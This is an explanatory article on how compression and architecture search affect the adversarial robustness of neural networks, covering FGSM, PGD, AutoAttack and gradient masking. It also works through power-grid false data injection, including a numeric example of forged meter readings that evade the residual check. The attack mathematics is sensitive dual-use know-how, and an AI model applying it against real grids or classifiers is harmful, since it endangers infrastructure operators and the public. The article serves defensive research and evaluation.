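# Adversarial vulnerability of compressed neural networks, and architecture search for robustness

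## Compression, adversarial examples and architecture search: the basics

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function turns inputs, such as photographs, into useful outputs, such as the label "cat". Large networks have millions or billions of weights, more than a phone, a camera or a microcontroller can easily store and multiply. Engineers who want to run a network on such hardware usually compress it. They start with the trained network (the original) and derive a smaller one that gives nearly the same answers. The alternative is to build a small network from scratch, called a small-by-design model.

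Compression aims to preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs, not on inputs that an attacker has altered. Researchers have known since 2013 that a change too small for a person to notice can make an accurate image classifier fail. A compressed network might be easier to fool than its original, harder to fool, or about the same. The robustness of networks found by neural architecture search, in which a program rather than an engineer designs the network, is similarly uncertain because the search may or may not optimize for resistance to attack.

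### Making a network smaller

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, and the share of weights set to zero is called the sparsity. In a layer with three neurons and four inputs, each neuron multiplies every input by the corresponding weight in its row of the weight matrix and adds up the results.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
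| Neuron 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0.75 |
| Neuron 3 | −0.7 | 0.6 | −0.02 | 0.5 | 1.82 |

Unstructured pruning removes single weights, typically those closest to zero, whereas structured pruning removes whole neurons or filters, for example the rows with the lowest norm. *Nonlinear Dynamical Systems as Scalable and Efficient Physical Neural Networks* (2026) gives both criteria. At 50% sparsity, unstructured pruning deletes the six weights closest to zero and leaves neuron 1 with 0.9 and 0.4, neuron 2 with −0.3 alone, and neuron 3 with −0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. If all four inputs equal 1, the outputs move from 1.25, −0.15 and 0.38 to 1.3, −0.3 and 0.4, so the second doubles in magnitude while the other two barely change. Structured pruning of one neuron would instead delete the whole second row, including the −0.3, but keep the nearly useless −0.02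 in the third.

Structured pruning removes whole units, such as rows, and leaves a smaller layer that any chip can run faster, while the scattered zeros left by unstructured pruning save time only on chips or software that can skip them. However, structured pruning causes a larger loss of accuracy, according to the survey *Low-bit Model Quantization for Deep Neural Networks* (2025). In image networks, it usually removes filters, small grids of weights that each slide across the picture and respond to one pattern. Engineers often fine-tune the pruned network, which means training it a little longer so that the remaining weights can make up for the lost ones.

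Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it in fewer bits. The simplest scheme lays a uniform grid over the range of the weights and rounds each weight to the nearest grid point. For a grid that is symmetric around zero and uses *b* bits, the step size Δ and the rounded weight ŵ are

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad \hat{w} = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/\Delta).$$

Suppose the weights are 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04. With 4 bits, the step is 0.70/7 = 0.1, so the device stores the whole numbers 7, −3, 1 and 0, and the network computes with 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. Rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, 0.05, but that is enough to turn the smallest weight into 0. With 8 bits, the step falls to about 0.0055 and the last weight becomes 0.0386. Compared with the usual 32-bit weights, 8-bit weights take a quarter of the memory and 4-bit weights take an eighth.

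Many schemes also round the activations, the values passed between layers. Rounding can happen after training (post-training quantisation) or during it (quantisation-aware training), a distinction that *Chopping and distilling variational autoencoders for real-time anomaly detection* (2026) sets out for networks intended for specialised chips. In quantisation-aware training, the network computes with rounded values, so training can find weights that still work after rounding. This takes more effort than post-training quantisation but usually loses less accuracy.

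Low-rank factorisation replaces one large table of weights with the product of two thin ones. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. If two tables of 1,000 by 50 and 50 by 1,000 multiply to something close to the original table, the layer needs only 100,000. Engineers often find the thin tables with singular value decomposition, which *Frugal Machine Learning for Energy-efficient, and Resource-aware Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes. This method splits the original table into independent directions, each with a number (its singular value) that measures how strongly the layer amplifies it. The engineer keeps only the directions with the largest singular values.

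Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". The student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every class, not just from the correct label. These probabilities are softened to give the less likely classes more weight. A rating of 70% cat, 25% fox and 5% car carries more information than the label "cat". Most surveys count distillation as compression, although the student doesn't reuse the teacher's weights. Engineers also combine compression methods, and the order can matter. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points out that each step changes the functions the network can represent, which in turn changes the best settings for the next step.

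### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model give a wrong output. Forged meter readings fed to a power grid's monitoring system, an attack known as false data injection, are adversarial examples just as altered images are.

To make "slightly" precise, researchers fix a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon). The most common version limits how far any single pixel value may move. Digital images store brightness in 256 levels, from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift each value by up to eight levels. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this budget as its example of the field's classic, simple threat model, and says that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved. Researchers don't expect real attackers to respect such a limit. *On Evaluating Adversarial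 Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that it is still worth studying because a network that fails within the budget will almost certainly fail outside it too, although robustness within the budget does not guarantee robustness to realistic attacks.

Within the budget, the attacker looks for the input that does the most damage. The measure of damage is the loss, the same quantity that training reduces. For classifiers this is normally the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class: about 0.1 when that probability is 90%, and 2.3 when it is 10%. With θ for the weights, x for the input, y for its correct label and L for the loss, the worst-case input is

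$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{x'\,:\,\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y),$$

where the condition under the maximum states that no pixel value moves by more than ε. Strictly speaking, an attack succeeds only if the network then chooses a wrong class. The loss is a convenient stand-in, because it changes smoothly while the chosen class jumps, and an attacker can follow a smooth quantity uphill.

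The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this in one step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for each pixel value the direction in which the loss rises, and moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

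Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the success of this crude method to linearity. Suppose a neuron has *n* inputs whose weights have average size *m*. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the small changes all push the output the same way, and it grows by ε × m × n. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, *n* is 150,528, so with weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 8/255, the output moves by about 47. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the output by about 0.12. A network's Lipschitz constant measures how far the whole network can magnify a small change, and arguments about compression often rely on it.

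FGSM measures the gradient once, at the unaltered image, and trusts it over the whole distance. In a real network the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps of size α and measures the gradient again after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. If a pixel starts at level 100, with a budget of eight levels and a step size of two, four upward steps bring it to 108 and a fifth leaves it there. Attackers often run PGD from several random starting points within the budget and keep the best result, because a single run can get stuck.

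Both methods need the network's gradients, so they assume an attacker with access to its internals. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the architecture, weights and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about these and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

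An attacker who cannot access a model's gradients can use a transfer attack. The attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model whose gradients are available, then uses them against the target. This works because different networks trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reported misclassification rates of 96% and 89% against commercial classifiers from Amazon and Google after only 800 queries to each. For a compressed model, the obvious substitute is the uncompressed original, which the developer may have published.

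Security researchers nevertheless measure robustness mainly in the white-box setting, because a network that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, and because the details of a product seldom stay secret once customers have it. Worst-case testing is useful even where no attacker exists, since random tests can miss rare faults. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion inputs.

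### Training against attacks

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ordinary training raises only clean accuracy, and the standard way to raise the other is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated as training proceeds. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

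$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most for each training image. The outer minimum is training, which chooses the weights that minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the data (𝔼 denotes the average). In practice, for each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images with their correct labels.

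With a seven-step attack, each update in adversarial training needs roughly eight gradient computations instead of one. Adversarial training also tends to lower clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues argued that it needs a bigger network too, because a boundary between classes that stays some distance from every training image is more complicated than one that only separates them. If they are right, compression and robustness conflict, though how strongly is a separate question.

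### Why a weak attack flatters a network

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that a better attack would find. Suppose that 60 of 100 test images have an adversarial example within the budget, and a weak attack finds one for only 35 of them. The measured robust accuracy will be 65%, when the true figure is 40%. A weaker attack gives a looser limit, and PGD is weaker if it uses too few steps, a badly chosen step size or an unsuitable loss function.

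The most misleading cause is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients no longer help an attacker find adversarial examples, although the examples still exist. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term and showed that examples built on a substitute model could get past such a defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that were accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partially.

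They traced the effect to several sources. Gradients can be missing or wrong because the network contains an operation without a useful derivative, or random because the defence adds randomness. They can also vanish or explode because the computation is very deep.

Quantisation is a natural candidate for the missing kind. Rounding turns a smooth function into a series of flat steps. With a step of 0.1, activations of 0.62 and 0.63 both become 0.6, so the measured slope between them is zero, while 0.66 becomes 0.7. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that a heavily quantised network can look resistant for this reason alone. The problem comes from rounding activations, which puts the steps between the input and the loss. If only the weights are rounded, the output still varies smoothly with the input. Athalye and colleagues proposed running the network forwards with its real rounding,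 but computing the gradient as if the rounding step were absent. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still good enough to attack with.

They also listed symptoms by which an experimenter can suspect masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the budget still fails on some inputs.
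- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Masking can also arise in a network that nobody tried to defend. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores to probabilities. Scores of 5 and 3 give the first class a probability of 88%. Scores of 500 and 300 lead to the same decision, but the probability is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction in which to change the input. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this problem in networks trained to read marks on ballots.

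*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack in response to such failures. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size: they start with large steps, halve them when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that divides one gap between class scores by another, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the loss. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients, which makes it useful against masking.

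Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published deterministic models. They measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, while that of another defence fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. On a further network, the self-adjusting PGD with cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, but the full ensemble reduced it to 40.22%, which shows the value of combining attacks. AutoAttack remains a popular benchmark in 2026, but Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test, and a defence with an unusual design still needs to be tested with an attack built against that design.

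Comparing a compressed network's robustness with the original's can mislead. If a quantised copy withstands PGD better than the original under the same settings, rounding may have made the copy more robust, or it may only have made PGD worse at finding adversarial examples that still exist.

### Letting a program design the network

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the choice of which operations a network contains and how they connect. Every NAS method has a search space (the set of designs it may consider), a search strategy (the rule for choosing which designs to try), and a way to evaluate the designs it tries.

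Most architecture search methods look for a good cell, a small building block, and stack copies of it rather than searching freely over whole networks. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes the cell as a graph with no loops. Each node is an intermediate result (for images, a stack of processed pictures), and each arrow between two nodes carries operations such as a convolution, which slides filters over the picture, or an identity link, which passes the data on unchanged. Each node adds up the results from its incoming arrows. A cell with 14 possible arrows, each of which may carry a convolution, an identity link, both or neither, has 4¹⁴ possible designs, or about 268 million.

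There are several ways to search such a space. An evolutionary search keeps a pool of designs, makes small random changes to them, and replaces the worst designs with the best new ones. A reinforcement learning search trains a second model to propose designs, using their scores as the reward. A gradient-based search blends all the operations on each arrow in adjustable proportions, trains the proportions along with the weights, and then keeps the operation with the largest proportion.

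Evaluating candidates takes most of the compute in an architecture search. The most reliable way to score a design is to train it fully and test it, and early searches that did so thousands of times used thousands of GPU-days. If the score includes robustness and every candidate needs adversarial training, the compute multiplies again. The usual shortcut is to train a supernet, one large network that contains every candidate, just once. To score a candidate, the researcher switches off all the operations that do not belong to it and tests what is left with the weights it inherits. The method relies on candidates ranking in roughly the same order with inherited weights as they would after training on their own, even if the scores themselves differ. After the search, the researcher normally trains the winner again from scratch.

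A search for robustness has at least two goals, clean accuracy and robust accuracy, and often a third, small size. One way to handle them is a weighted sum: add the goals into a single score, with a weight λ (lambda) that fixes how much a point of robust accuracy counts against a point of clean accuracy. The term multiplied by λ is then the robust objective. Here are five invented candidates, with their scores for three choices of λ:

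| Candidate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 45 | **116.5** | 139 | 184 |
| B | 92 | 47.5 | 115.75 | 139.5 | 187 |
| C | 91 | 50 | 116 | **141** | 191 |
| D | 90 | 47 | 113.5 | 137 | 184 |
| E | 88 | 52 | 114 | 140 | **192** |

The winner depends on λ, which somebody has to choose before seeing the trade-off. The other approach leaves that choice until the end and first finds the Pareto front, the set of candidates for which no other is better on one goal and at least as good on the rest. C is better than D on both goals, so D is excluded and A, B, C and E remain. The engineer then chooses among them after seeing the actual trade-offs. The front also includes candidates that a weighted sum would miss. No value of λ selects B, because B beats A only when λ is above 0.8 and beats C only when λ is below 0.4.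 Yet B is the best choice for an engineer who needs at least 92% clean accuracy and as much robustness as possible.

Either approach is only as reliable as its estimates of robust accuracy. To save time, a search may score its candidates with FGSM or a few steps of PGD. Selecting among many designs will then favour those on which the quick attack fails, including designs with masked gradients as well as truly robust ones. The selected design therefore needs to be tested with a stronger attack than the one used in the search.

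## Microcontroller models, larger models and false data injection

A microcontroller is a cheap, low-power chip that runs devices such as thermostats and fitness trackers. A typical one has 128 kB of working memory and 1 MB of storage, compared with 4 GB and 64 GB for a phone (Saha, Sandha and Srivastava, 2022, *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware*). Compression often cannot shrink a large network enough to fit. In their example, several compression steps together reduce AlexNet, an image classifier, from 240 MB to 6.9 MB, which is still about seven times too big. Engineers therefore often use models designed to be small. Most research on compression and robustness compares a network with a compressed copy of itself, so it leaves these models out.

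### Ten small models and thirteen larger ones

In *TinyML has a Security Problem*, an undated student project, Saha, Pahwa and Ammar attacked models designed to be small. ("TinyML" is the usual name for machine learning on microcontrollers.) The project probably dates from 2022, because it cites the 2022 review as still under review. They compared 10 microcontroller models with 13 larger ones on three tasks: classifying the small colour images of CIFAR-10, recognising spoken keywords, and recognising a person's activity from wearable sensors.

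| Task | Larger models: number, parameters | Clean accuracy | Microcontroller models: number, parameters | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 6, from 4.07 to 23.62 million | 89.7–97.0% | 3, from 79,000 to 570,000 | 87.1–87.7% |
| Keywords | 4, from 95,000 to 1.29 million | 82.4–93.9% | 2, from 19,000 to 25,000 | 76.0–92.2% |
| Activity | 3, from 200,000 to 3.03 million | 97.3–99.7% | 5, from 150 to 1,060 | 72.0–98.6% |

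Saha and colleagues consider an attacker who disturbs what the sensor picks up, for example with a printed patch in front of a camera, ultrasound, or noise that disrupts a motion sensor. This attacker doesn't know the model's weights and can't query the model. The experiments, however, used white-box FGSM and PGD, so the results apply to a much stronger attacker. Saha and colleagues justify this choice by pointing out that adversarial perturbations often transfer between models.

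Saha and colleagues pooled the three tasks and found the microcontroller models 4.4% to 11.4% less robust under FGSM and 1.0% to 10.9% less robust under PGD, depending on the strength of the perturbation. They found no significant correlation between a model's size and its robustness across tasks, although the small models were less robust on average within a task. Both can be true because "large" means something different in each task. For example, two of the three microcontroller models for images have more parameters than the smallest of the larger activity models, which has 200,000.

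The pooled gap is hard to attribute to size. Half of the small models recognise activities, compared with three of the 13 larger ones, so if activity models are easier to disturb, a gap would appear even if size had no effect. The models also differ in design. Among the small activity models, Bonsai is a decision tree and ProtoNN classifies an input by comparing it with stored prototypes.

Saha and colleagues also observed that small models that read raw sensor data tended to be less robust than those that read precomputed features, such as averages. Models designed by architecture search were more sensitive to small perturbations than models designed by people. Small models pretrained on a different task were also more sensitive than small models trained from scratch. An experiment with 23 models cannot separate all these influences from the effect of size.

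The way they measured robustness causes a further problem. Their "adversarial accuracy" is

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i, \qquad q_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the prediction for } x_i^{adv} \text{ equals the prediction for } x_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The correct label does not appear in this formula, so a model that outputs "walking" for every input would score 100%. An input that the model already misclassifies counts as a success if the prediction stays the same, which it often does because FGSM and PGD push the model away from the correct label. This is how a version of ProtoNN with 72% clean accuracy reached 78% adversarial accuracy. At most 28 of those 78 points can come from wrong predictions that stayed wrong, so its robust accuracy in the usual sense is between 50% and 72%.

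This measure makes inaccurate models look more robust, because it gives them credit for wrong answers that stay unchanged. The small models average 86.2% clean accuracy, against 93.8% for the larger ones, yet with no perturbation every model scores 100% on the measure. The measure therefore probably understates how much worse the small models perform under a weak attack. It may also explain why the project found accurate models more sensitive to small perturbations, since they have fewer wrong answers to leave unchanged. Saha and colleagues suggested overfitting as the cause.

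### Shrinking one network in several ways

A cleaner way to test the effect of size is to start with one network and shrink it. *The Effects of Compounded Model Size Reductions on Adversarial Robustness* (Austria, Begoli and Sadovnik, 2025), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, does this with quantisation, pruning and clustering, both singly and in combination. Clustering sorts the weights into a few groups and gives each group one shared value, so the device stores only a short group number for each weight. The researchers used FGSM and PGD to generate adversarial examples for both training and testing.

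The reductions generally lowered robustness, the same direction of effect as in the student project. However, combining them did no more harm than applying them individually, and some techniques improved resistance to small perturbations. This matters because engineers often need both pruning and quantisation to fit a network on a microcontroller. If the damage from each step added up, the smallest models would be far more fragile than tests of single techniques suggest.

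*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (Vora et al., 2023) found instead that pruned networks were about as robust as their originals. The result may differ because these networks had no adversarial training, and so had less robustness to lose. It may also differ because Vora et al. crafted the adversarial examples on the original networks and then tested them on the pruned ones, which is a weaker test than attacking the pruned networks through their own gradients.

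### A search that counts adversarial error

The second half of the student project offers a remedy: a neural architecture search that treats vulnerability as one more cost. The search looks for the design Ω, meaning the network's structure, weights and settings, that minimises a weighted sum:

$$f_{opt}(\Omega) = \lambda_1 f_{error} + \lambda_2 f_{flash} + \lambda_3 f_{SRAM} + \lambda_4 f_{latency} + \lambda_5 f_{adv}.$$

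The first term is the model's error on validation data, which the search keeps separate from the training data. Flash is the permanent storage that holds the model, and SRAM is the working memory that holds intermediate results. The term for each memory equals minus the fraction of its capacity that the model uses, or infinity if the model does not fit. Because of the minus sign, the search favours designs that fill the chip. The latency term, which is the number of arithmetic operations divided by a target, counters this by penalising slow models. The last term is the robust objective, 1 − *A*, the share of validation inputs for which an attack changes the prediction.

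The Bayesian search fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the scores of the designs tried so far. This model estimates the score of each untried design and how uncertain that estimate is. The search then trains a design with either a promising or a very uncertain estimate, measures its score, updates the Gaussian process and repeats. Each candidate gets ordinary training followed by a single FGSM attack on the validation data, so the robust objective adds very little compute.

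Saha and colleagues tried the search on three kinds of activity model: Bonsai, ProtoNN and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along a series of sensor readings. They ran a separate TCN search for each of three circuit boards. The "possible robust accuracy" column below gives the range of robust accuracy, in the usual sense, that is consistent with the first two numbers if both come from the same inputs.

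| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy *A* (%) | Possible robust accuracy (%) | Size (kB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCN, designed by hand | 93 | 18 | 11–18 | 68.8 |
| TCN, board F746, without robust objective | 90 | 20 | 10–20 | 44.4 |
| TCN, board F746, with robust objective | 97 | 44 | 41–44 | 101.4 |
| TCN, board F446, without | 93 | 14 | 7–14 | 54.9 |
| TCN, board F446, with | 93 | 27 | 20–27 | 69.0 |
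| TCN, board L476, without | 90 | 14.3 | 4.3–14.3 | 38.7 |
| TCN, board L476, with | 95 | 36.3 | 31.3–36.3 | 97.0 |
| ProtoNN, designed by hand | 72 | 78 | 50–72 | 27.8 |
| ProtoNN, without | 71 | 72 | 43–71 | 1.2 |
| ProtoNN, with | 70 | 76 | 46–70 | 20.4 |
| Bonsai, designed by hand | 73 | 19.6 | 0–19.6 | 14.9 |
| Bonsai, without | 71 | 18.6 | 0–18.6 | 1.5 |
| Bonsai, with | 72 | 20.6 | 0–20.6 | 1.5 |

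The project reports an average gain of 9%, which matches the difference between the mean score of the five designs found with the robust objective (40.8) and that of the other eight (31.8). The gains varied widely between models. The TCN gained 24, 13 and 22 points on the three boards, while ProtoNN gained 4 and Bonsai 2. The hand-designed ProtoNN still scored higher than either version that the search found.

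The TCN results show a gain in robust accuracy despite the flawed measure. On every board, the lowest possible robust accuracy with the robust objective is higher than the highest possible without it. For ProtoNN and Bonsai, the ranges overlap almost completely, so the figures show no clear gain.

Size may explain part of the TCN's improvement. On the F746 board, the robust design is 2.3 times as large as the one found without the robust objective and performs 2.7 times as many operations. The gain was smallest on the F446 board, where the robust design is only a quarter larger. But size does not seem to be the whole explanation. The hand-designed TCN, at 68.8 kB, is almost exactly as large as the robust design for the F446 board, but it scores 18 and the robust design scores 27. The hand-designed TCN is also larger than all three TCNs found without the robust objective, yet does no better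 than the best of them. Settling the question would require repeating the search without the robust objective for designs as large as the robust ones, which the researchers did not do.

Luck in the search may also explain some of the 24-point gain. On the F746 board, the search without the robust objective settled on a model with 90% clean accuracy, although a 97% model fitted on the same board. That search may have stopped too early, though the latency term may instead have outweighed the seven points of accuracy. The project gives only one result per setting, so we can't tell how much repeated searches would vary.

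FGSM is also a weak attack for scoring candidates, because masked gradients easily defeat it. In an extreme case from *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019), a network trained on FGSM examples kept 94.18% accuracy against FGSM examples made with its own gradients, but only 51.65% against examples made with another network. The designs in the student project were not trained this way and may not have the same problem. But Saha and colleagues do not name the attack used to produce the scores in their comparison, and the gains need to be confirmed with a stronger attack such as AutoAttack.

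### False data injection in power grids

Saha and colleagues also write that compressed models are more prone than larger ones to "false data injection". The term comes from research on power grids. A control centre cannot measure the whole state of a grid directly, so it estimates it from meter readings. The estimate guides decisions such as whether a power station should produce more. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that an attacker could corrupt this estimate without triggering the standard check for faulty meters.

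In the simplified linear model of a grid that they used, the readings are

$$z = Hx + e,$$

where *z* lists the meter readings, *x* lists the unknown state variables (usually voltage angles at the grid's junctions) and *e* lists the meters' errors. The matrix *H* depends on the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. A grid normally has more meters than state variables, so the readings never agree perfectly. The control centre picks the estimate that fits them best:

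$$\hat{x} = (H^TWH)^{-1}H^TWz,$$

where *W* gives more weight to more precise meters. It then computes the readings that this estimate implies, *H*x̂, and compares them with the real ones. If the size of the difference, the residual ‖*z* − *H*x̂‖, exceeds a threshold, the control centre assumes that some readings are bad.

Suppose that an attacker adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any error that the attacker wants to plant in the estimate. The formula for the estimate is linear, so the new estimate is x̂ + *c*, and the new difference is

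$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

The attack leaves the residual unchanged. The attacker has added the amounts by which the readings would change if the grid's state had shifted by *c*, so the forged readings are as consistent with each other as the original ones were.

A grid with three junctions, A, B and C, makes this concrete. Let C's voltage angle be zero by convention, so that the unknowns are the angles at A and B. If all lines have the same properties and the units are convenient, the flow along each line equals the difference between the angles at its ends. Three meters measure the flows from A to C, from B to C and from A to B:

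$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Case | Readings | Estimated angles at A and B | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest readings | 5.2, 2.0, 2.9 | 5.1, 2.1 | 0.17 |
| Attacker adds 3 to the first meter | 8.2, 2.0, 2.9 | 7.1, 3.1 | 1.91 |
| Attacker adds 3 to the first and third meters | 8.2, 2.0, 5.9 | 8.1, 2.1 | 0.17 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the control centre detects the crude forgery in the second row. The third row uses *c* = (3, 0), which gives *a* = (3, 0, 3). This attack makes the estimate for A wrong by 3 and goes undetected.

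In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 junctions, Liu and colleagues could usually plant a chosen error in one state variable by altering only 10 of the 1,122 meters. The attack is still difficult, as the longer journal version of their paper explains (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011). The attacker must know the current *H*, which changes whenever a line goes out of service, and must alter meters that are often behind fences. The linear model also becomes inaccurate for large grids, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. Later researchers have relaxed the need to know *H*. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (2026) describes "blind" attacks that infer suitable directions from past readings, though they are likely to work less well when those readings are scarce or out of date.

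### Compressed detectors of false data

The attack of Liu and colleagues exploits a least-squares formula and involves no neural network, so compression can matter only if the operator adds one, for example as a second detector that labels each set of readings as normal or forged. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) describes how an attacker would evade both checks at once. The attacker finds the smallest further change δ that, when added to the forged readings *z* + *a*, makes the network label them normal. This change must also have the same form as *a*, *H* times some vector, so that the residual stays the same. A more robust network requires a larger δ, so if compressed models really are more prone to false data injection, a compressed detector should fail at a smaller δ than its original.

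The claim is an extrapolation from images to sensor readings, because all five papers that Saha and colleagues cite for it study image classifiers. Lin and colleagues attacked quantised networks with altered pictures of objects and house numbers, and *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* combines pruning with adversarial training. The other three are a paper on a pruning method (HYDRA), a Cambridge study of attacks that transfer between compressed networks and their originals, and a paper on a method that optimises compression and robustness together. Saha and colleagues' 2022 review makes the same claim, citing three of the five papers.

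Direct evidence on the security of microcontroller models is scarce. Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TinyML Security*, counted about 347 publications on TinyML models, hardware and software between 2015 and 2023, and only nine on security. They describe one attack on a microcontroller device that classifies a series of sensor readings. The attack made small changes to the data and succeeded 95.76% of the time at its highest strength. This shows that such devices are vulnerable, but without the same attack on a larger model, it doesn't show how model size affects vulnerability.

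*Efficient Adversarial Detection Frameworks for Vehicle-to-Microgrid Services in Edge Computing* (Omara and Kantarci, 2025) is the closest test of the claim. A microgrid is a small local electricity network, and in their scenario electric cars feed power into it during an outage. Forged smart-meter readings could misdirect that power. Their detector, a convolutional network, labels readings as benign or malicious. Omara and Kantarci simulated forgeries, such as under-reported power, using records from 70 industrial sites, and used several attacks to disguise malicious readings as benign.

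They first ran a Bayesian architecture search for accurate detectors, ignoring size, then pruned, quantised and fine-tuned the best ones. Compression reduced the final detector from 20 MB to 1.35 MB and its accuracy from 94.5% to 92.7%. Pruning or quantisation alone saved much less memory and lowered accuracy more, by 7.5 and 4.6 points respectively. The table shows the share of attacks that the detector caught before and after compression, when the attacker had either 20% or all of the detector's training data. BIM is PGD without the random starting point, and C&W searches for the smallest change that fools the model.

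| Attack | Original, 20% of data | Compressed, 20% of data | Original, all data | Compressed, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.5% | 91.0% | 87.0% | 84.0% |
| BIM | 92.0% | 90.2% | 86.0% | 83.3% |
| C&W | 91.5% | 89.6% | 85.0% | 82.3% |

Compression lowered accuracy against the less informed attacker by 1.5 to 1.9 points, about the same as the 1.8-point drop in general accuracy. Against the better informed attacker, it lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 3.0 points, so at most about one point looks like extra vulnerability to attack. This only weakly supports Saha and colleagues' claim.

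Unlike in the grid attack, the forged readings in this experiment did not have to pass a residual check. Omara and Kantarci's "white-box" attacker has all the training data but not the detector's weights, and an attacker with the weights might widen the gap. At 1.35 MB, even the compressed detector would not fit in the 1 MB of storage on a typical microcontroller.

A much simpler detector may be enough for the grid itself. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that six attacks that use deep learning to generate false data leave traces in the residuals. A two-sided test, which can flag residuals that are too small as well as too large, detected these attacks 89% to 99% of the time without training on examples of attacks. When the researchers varied the size and shape of the meters' noise for one of the attacks, the test still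 detected it 70% to 88% of the time, with false alarms on 4% to 6% of normal readings.

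## How rounding to few bits changes an attack

Many accelerator chips for microcontroller-class devices run only quantised networks, as Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking TinyML*, so rounding is the compression step that engineers can least avoid on these devices. Rounding can erase the small changes an attack makes, and reducing the number of colour levels in the input image defends against some attacks. But Lin and colleagues found in 2019 that rounding the activations inside a network made it easier to fool. Other researchers reported the opposite, and much of the disagreement comes from attack methods that are poorly suited to rounded networks.

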